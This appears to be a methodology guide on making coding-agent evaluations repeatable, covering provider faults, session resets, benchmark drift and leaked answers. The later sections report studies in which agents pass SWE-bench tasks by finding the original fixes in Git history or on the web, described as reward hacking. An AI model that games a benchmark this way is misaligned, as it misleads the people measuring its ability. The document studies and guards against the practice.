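Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, but 10% of its requests still fail after the retries. Its score would be 67.5%, which reflects the host's capacity as well as the model's ability. Counting errors as wrong answers is a sensible way to rate providers, but Epoch AI doesn't normally do it when it rates models. Anyone who uses such scores to compare answers also needs the error rate.

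Small gaps between providers could also be due to chance. At a score of 75%, the average of four runs over 198 questions has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so two identical providers could differ by 4 points.

The interface matters even when the host stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on an agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate.

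Moonshot has tested other companies' versions of its models more systematically. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those of its official service. It checks whether each tool call has the required format and how closely the host agrees with the official service about when to call a tool. The second measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official calls that the host made. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025:

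| Host | Replies with tool calls | Correctly formatted | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | At least 73% |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.9% | At least 73% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | At least 73% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% | 68.1% |

When Moonshot ran its official service several times, the agreement score averaged only 76%, so it accepts any host that scores above 73%. Without this comparison of the service with itself, every host would have looked faulty.

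A provider's results for one model do not carry over to another. All of DeepInfra's tool calls for an older Kimi model, K2 0905, had the correct format. At its rate of malformed calls for K2 Thinking, a code review with 50 tool calls would contain about six malformed ones, and the agent would have to take extra steps to recover.

These figures are a year old, and the hosts may have fixed the faults. Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one, released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including some that require long mathematical answers, because short tests can miss caching bugs and losses of precision. It gives reference scores for the official service, such as 98.4% on the 2025 mathematics competition. Moonshot also promises a public leaderboard of other hosts. An engineer can run most of the checks on a host before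 starting a study.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at hosted open models in the last three months of 2025. They argue that customers use a service defined by the model variant, provider, interface, context length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Providers mostly charged close to the developer's own price, but their speed, context length and error handling varied much more. Some providers were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%. In a session of 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one slow reply would be 26% at a rate of 0.3% and over 99% at a rate of 5%.

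Li, He and colleagues also found providers that reported a failed request as a success and returned an empty reply. A harness might treat the empty reply as the agent's final message and end the code review. The session would then look as if the agent had found no bugs.

Li, He and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between providers, a conflict of interest they disclose. Their data support claims about speed and errors, but they did not test whether the providers' answers were equally good or whether each provider ran the weights it advertised.

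### A fault inside one provider's service

Buying directly from a model's developer avoids many, but not all, of these problems. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults that had affected Claude since August while the model names stayed the same.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, which gave worse replies. A routine change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The same fault affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults, which began on 25 and 26 August, disrupted how the software picked tokens and did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

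Anthropic's documentation at the time, *All models*, described models with the same snapshot date as identical across all platforms. The weights can be identical even when the replies differ.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If 16% of requests were misrouted independently, almost every session with 50 requests would contain a few replies from the wrong servers. If routing were completely sticky and all sessions were the same length, 16% of sessions would get all their replies from the wrong servers, and the rest would be unaffected.

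Such a fault would be hard to detect from the frequency of each finding alone. Suppose the agent reports the missing permission check in 30% of normal sessions and 10% of affected ones. If 16% of sessions are affected, the overall frequency falls to 26.8%, and an engineer would need about 3,100 sessions each before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

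### Repeats that changed route

A provider can also change because an account runs out of credit. In *UNSATZ*, Ji and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 repeat the task of finding a system's hidden equations. They planned to run each repeat through the same route as the agent's first attempt at that system, either the developer's own interface or OpenRouter. The accounts with the developers ran out of credit partway through, so 34 of the 80 repeats moved to OpenRouter.

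The main ranking is still valid because it depends only on the first attempts, in which GPT solved 48 of 80 systems and Claude solved 38. The consistency figures for DeepSeek and Gemini are also still valid, since the switch did not affect their 320 repeats.

GPT and Claude got the same result as on their first attempt in 62 of 80 repeats (78%). This figure fairly describes how often repeats agreed across the routes used, but it does not measure repeatability under one configuration. The same applies to the intraclass correlations for these two models. A real difference between routes would normally add disagreement, so the models may be more repeatable under one configuration than they were here.

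There is also no good evidence that the switch was harmless. A comparison of the 34 repeats that moved with the 46 that kept their planned route would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were about 32 percentage points or more.

*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) handles a similar problem well. One of its experiments was meant to repeat an earlier design, but the models, access route, settings and number of runs all changed at once. The paper therefore presents the experiment as a check on a different set of models, not as a replication.

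### When the provider won't stay fixed

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether agent A or agent B is better at finding the missing permission check, and runs 40 sessions of A on Monday and 40 of B on Tuesday. The agents are equally good, but on Monday night the provider installs software that ignores the reasoning effort. Each agent's chance of reporting the bug falls from 50% to 25%. With typical luck, the counts would be:

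| Schedule | Agent | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate days | A | 20 of 40 | | 20 of 40 |
| Separate days | B | | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Interleaved | A | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 40 |
| Interleaved | B | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 40 |

On separate days, Fisher's test gives p = 0.037, and the engineer concludes that A is better. If a and b are the agents' true averages and d is the effect of the day, the expected difference is

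(a − b) + (d_Monday − d_Tuesday)

More sessions reduce the random error around this number but do not change the second bracket, so with 400 sessions per agent the engineer would be even more confident in the wrong answer.

Interleaving removes the second bracket by running both agents each day. The simplest method is to run them in pairs, close together in time, and toss a coin for which goes first. Interleaving works only if the change affects both agents equally. If the new software damages long prompts and only A writes them, A will still do worse relative to B on Tuesday, so the engineer should check each day's result as well as the total.

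If interleaving is impossible, for example because B did not exist on Monday, the engineer can include a reference agent, which never changes, in every batch. If the reference agent reports the bug in 18 of 40 sessions on Monday and 8 of 40 on Tuesday, A and B each beat that day's reference result by 5 points, and the apparent advantage of A disappears. The corrected difference is noisier because it combines four averages instead of two. Its standard error here is about 15 points, compared with 10 for the uncorrected difference. The reference agent also has to use the same provider and model name as the others, or its results will not reflect the change.

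An engineer estimating the frequency for a single agent should spread the sessions over several days. Suppose the true frequency averages 40% but varies between days with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Forty sessions on one day would give a standard error of 12.5 points, while four sessions on each of ten days would give 8.2. The usual binomial formula gives 7.7 points in both cases, which is much too low for the single day.

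Holding the provider fixed depends on good records. For every reply, the harness should save the time, the route, the host if the gateway identifies it, the model name in the reply, any fingerprint, and any errors or retries. The engineer also needs a rule for provider failures before the study starts. *When the harness decides success* (2026) registered such a rule in advance. One of 9,680 sessions with one model failed because the provider was temporarily unavailable, and the researchers reran it once. The saved error code may not explain a failure. For example, OpenAI has let customers set a hard spending limit since July 2026, and requests over the limit return error 429, which providers also use for rate limits.

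Before pooling batches, the engineer should test whether the service changed between them. Comparing how often a finding appears in each batch is a weak test, because at a frequency of around 40% it takes about 185 sessions per batch to estimate the difference to within 10 percentage points. Single replies are much cheaper than sessions, so the engineer can send a few hundred fixed requests with every batch and compare the length of the replies, the share with tool calls and the share with malformed tool calls. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the engineer can shuffle the replies between the two batches many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

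These probes can detect a change that doesn't affect the code review, or miss one that appears only late in a long session. If they detect a change, reporting the batches separately is safer than discarding the batch with the less welcome result.

### One provider or several

A team that wants to compare two prompts or harnesses should use one pinned provider, because differences between hosts would only add noise. This gives the most repeatable results, but they may depend on a fault at that host. For example, someone who tested gpt-oss through OpenRouter on Amazon Bedrock at the time of Epoch AI's experiment could have run hundreds of consistent sessions and concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference.

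Testing several providers gives better evidence about what users will experience, especially with open models. With a budget of 100 sessions, the engineer could run 20 at each of five providers. If the agent reports the missing check in 8, 7, 9, 8 and 0 of them, the fifth provider needs investigation, and the overall frequency of 32% matches none of the five. An average is meaningful only if the engineer weights each provider by how many users it serves. A team that will always use one provider needs the other four only to check whether its own is unusual.

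A reasonable compromise is to develop and compare agents on one provider, then repeat the final comparison on a second. If agent A beats agent B by a similar margin on both, A's advantage probably does not depend on one company's serving software, even if both agents find fewer bugs on the second.

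## Holding the source tree fixed

A report of a missing permission check refers to particular lines in particular files. If someone edits those files between sessions, the later sessions estimate a different frequency, even with the same runtime and provider.

Suppose the engineer asks the agent on Monday to review the main branch of the document-sharing site. A branch is a name that moves to the newest version whenever someone adds work. The agent reports the missing check. On Tuesday a colleague commits a fix, and on Wednesday the agent reviews the main branch again and doesn't mention the check. Wednesday's files no longer had the bug, so that session doesn't show how often the agent finds it in Monday's files. If the engineer counts this as one report in two sessions, they might wrongly conclude that the finding failed to repeat, or that Monday's report was a false alarm. Running more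 sessions on Monday's version would avoid both mistakes.

Even an unrelated commit can affect a session. A new file changes the list of files the agent sees at the start, and the agent may then read different files. It is safest to treat every version of the tree as a separate configuration.

Holding the source tree fixed matters because popular projects change quickly. Wu and colleagues scanned a single version of Pillow. If they had scanned the newest version every month instead, the 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later fixed would have disappeared from the results one fix at a time, however reliable the agent was.

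### What a commit hash leaves open

Git, the most common version-control program, identifies each commit by a hash. It computes the hash from the tracked files, the commit message and the hash of the previous commit, among other things. Two engineers with the same commit hash therefore have the same tracked files and the same earlier history. They may still give the agent different material:

| Gap | What can go wrong | Remedy |
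|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted edits and untracked files | The agent reads a half-finished fix that exists only on one machine | Check out a fresh copy |
| Submodules (other repositories nested in this one) | Git records the expected version, but the folder may be empty or hold another version | Fetch the recorded versions and check them |
| Large files stored elsewhere | The commit contains only a short pointer, and the agent may see that instead of the file | Download the files before the first session |
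| Generated code | A newer generator writes different code from the same source | Generate it once and save the output |
| Dependencies without a lockfile | The installer picks the newest version that the project allows | Add a lockfile |
| Packages and web pages fetched during a session | The server returns something new | Provide a saved copy or block access |

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package the project needs. Without one, the project might accept any version of a web framework from 2.0 onwards, so Monday's session could install 2.3 and Wednesday's could install 2.4. If version 2.4 checks ownership before every deletion, the bug disappears even though the repository hasn't changed.

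Microsoft points out that a team may reasonably leave out the lockfile to measure how the agent chooses dependencies on its own. But sessions with and without a lockfile are different tests, so their counts should stay separate.

An engineer can close most of these gaps at once by preparing the complete folder, including submodules, large files, generated code and installed packages, and saving it as an archive with its own hash. The archive does not cover anything the agent downloads later.

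### Resetting between sessions

Each session should begin with the same prepared folder and no trace of the previous session. For the code review, the reset could work like this:

1. Copy the report and transcript out of the old container, then delete it.
2. Start a new container and unpack the archive.
3. Check the hash of the archive.
4. Make sure the caches are empty. Some test programs remember which tests failed last time, and an agent can read that record.
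5. Remove notes and memory files. Many harnesses keep these in the user's home folder, where a fresh checkout of the repository doesn't touch them.
6. Install the same instruction files and skills, which are saved instructions that the agent loads for certain kinds of work, and record their hashes.

Some teams also run a clean-up script. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, the script runs as soon as the container starts. It deletes untracked files, resets the source to the chosen commit, and removes tags and references to remote branches. It skips a few folders, including the one that usually holds installed Python packages. A script like this removes only what its author thought to include, so it works best inside a new container.

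Suppose the agent reports the missing check in 30% of clean sessions, but the engineer runs ten sessions in one folder. Each session saves any bug it finds to a notes file, and later sessions repeat whatever the notes contain. Session k then misses the bug only if it and all earlier sessions would have missed it independently, so it reports the bug with probability

1 − 0.7ᵏ

The probability that a session reports the bug rises from 30% for the first session to 66% for the third and 97% for the tenth. On average, 7.7 of the ten sessions report the bug, compared with 3 when the source tree is held fixed, and two randomly chosen sessions agree 75% of the time instead of 58%.

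Carry-over can also make the result unreliable even when it is correct on average. If the first session writes down whether the deletion code is safe and the other nine accept its verdict, the engineer has a 30% chance of seeing 10 reports out of 10 and a 70% chance of seeing none. The ten sessions then provide only as much information as one session. With 10 out of 10, the usual exact interval would run from 69% to 100%, which excludes the true value of 30%.

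Wu and colleagues' scanner can use the agent's verdicts to refine its filter for harmless code locations and reuse the filter in later scans. If it had done so between the ten Pillow scans, verdicts from the first scan could have removed candidates from the second. The team therefore fixed Pillow at commit d56032047d11 and froze a snapshot of 174 skills.

They also checked what reached the agent. Every scan found 30,594 matches, the frozen filter removed the same 21,584, and merging duplicates left the same 8,115 candidates. This check is worth copying because a matching commit hash would not have revealed a changed filter.

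Updating the skills can change the input substantially. An early scan of wolfSSL, an encryption library, produced 3,166 candidates with a smaller set of skills, and a later scan produced 6,099. The later scan deliberately used an old version of the code, so the skills may not explain the whole increase.

### Benchmark tasks that changed after release

Benchmark maintainers face the same problem, since people run their tasks for months or years after publication. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes a task from its first version that involved downloading from YouTube. The site kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

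Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28. They sorted the defects into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- In 12 tasks, a package, online service or web page had changed after release. The audit calls this task drift. This is three more than the benchmark's maintainers had counted in May.
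- In 8 tasks, the environment or its resource limits stopped valid solutions from working reliably.

Rerunning each task's reference solution, which is known to be correct, was the most dependable way to detect drift. The cheaper AI models that Buchanan and colleagues used as auditors agreed reasonably well on which tasks had defects but poorly on which had drifted. A rerun can still miss a change that leaves the reference solution working, such as a new web page that gives away the answer.

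Drift can make a task easier to pass. In one task, on fixing the layout of a document, a broken build left the grader without the original text to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Drift was the only defect in eight tasks. The repairs lowered the pass rate in six, raised it in one and left it unchanged in one. Most of the changes were a few points.

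The audit therefore gives little reason to think that drift greatly lowered scores. Some agents gained up to 12 points from all the repairs together, but about 63% of the total change on repaired tasks came from five tasks whose graders had rejected valid work. The ranking of 19 agents barely changed, although some moved by up to three places. The version still matters a great deal for an individual task, and Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a content hash for every task.

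An engineer can use the method for a code review by running a short script before each batch of sessions. The script installs the project, logs in as one user and tries to delete another user's document. If the deletion no longer works, something has changed, and the agent should not be blamed for missing the bug.

Graders can depend on outside servers too. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some SWE-bench Verified tasks fail intermittently because their tests contact websites that don't always respond.

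### When the repository contains the answer

The engineer might return to Monday's version by checking out Monday's commit in an ordinary copy of the repository. The files would then be correct, but Git's history may still include Tuesday's fix. An agent can list all the commits with one command, and if it sees "Add ownership check to delete", it can report the missing check without examining the deletion code, which would make the finding look highly repeatable.

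SWE-bench's tasks are bugs that developers have already fixed, and in 2025 agents could find some of the fixes in the repository history. The maintainers had tried to remove later commits but missed some. They have since corrected the environment images, but teams that saved older copies may still be using the exposed history.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history for an issue number, found the original fix and passed the tests. The paper notes that this is a sensible way to investigate a bug and that a human developer would do the same. But the result is hard to interpret if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can repair a bug that nobody has fixed.

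Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. They compared the public containers with copies that had identical files but no later history:

| Model | Solved with later history | Solved without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 points |
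| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 points |

Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain Gemini's result but is unlikely to explain the others. The scores of most other models in the study also changed little.

Exposed history can also distort a comparison between prompts. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing, its score in the public containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. A team that didn't know about the leak might have thought the new prompt improved debugging by 15 points. With neither the later history nor the extra instruction, the model scored 49.7%.

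The fault also affected SWE-bench Multilingual. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code for building its containers removed later history for Python projects but not for those in other languages. After a proper clean-up, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8 points. Each model made only one pass before the clean-up and one after, so the smaller drops, such as 2 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, could be due to chance.

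Removing the repository history does not help if the agent can find the fix online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 sessions of Claude Opus 4.8 at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of sessions and in the repository history in 9%. With both routes closed, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

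The auditor classified 63% of the successful sessions, or about 55% of all tasks, as retrieval, yet the score fell by only 14 points. The agent could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of ordinary documentation.

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point in Jain's test but 6.9 points in Gupta and colleagues' test. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain notes that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. A team therefore can't assume that a leak is harmless just because another team found no effect with the same model.

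Other software in the container can also give hints. In one of Jain's examples, an agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The source tree predated the fix, but the installed copy of jq was newer. When the agent failed to reproduce the bug with the installed program, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Jain's stricter set-up deletes the Git history and creates a new repository with a single commit, restoring the original history only for grading. During the session, the agent can reach only approved package registries, but even a registry can leak the answer if it offers a later release of the project under test. The new repository has a different commit hash, but Git also computes a hash of the files alone, which an engineer can compare to confirm that the source hasn't changed.

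Some tasks require the commit history, so deleting all of it would be wrong for them. *SWE-Time* (2026) gives an agent a report of something that used to work and asks which commit broke it. The benchmark builds a separate repository that keeps only the original commits up to a cutoff. This is also a good choice for the code review, because a developer who used the agent on Monday would have had the history up to Monday.

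### From one tree to others

Even when the source tree is held fixed, the measured frequency applies only to that tree. Wu and colleagues' other scans show how much results can differ between projects. In four of them, the agent received between 3,166 and 3,907 candidates. It judged one candidate to be a bug in OpenSSH, 22 in the Java library guava, 31 in wolfSSL and 46 in wxo-clients, a software kit for businesses. Differences in the configurations run on each project may explain some of this variation.

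To generalize, the engineer first has to define the finding more broadly, because the deletion bug in this repository does not exist in any other. The question could be how often the agent reports a missing ownership check in web applications that have one. Suppose the frequency averages 50% across such applications, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The formula for splitting a budget between tasks and sessions then gives these standard errors for the average:

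| Source trees × sessions per tree | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 30 points |
| 20 × 5 | 8 points |
| 100 × 1 | 5 points |

The trees have to be a reasonable sample of the applications the engineer cares about. Twenty successive commits of the document-sharing site would not qualify, because they share nearly all their code. Old public repositories provide many confirmed bugs, but the fixes are often online. Jain therefore prefers private repositories, although outsiders then can't repeat the sessions.
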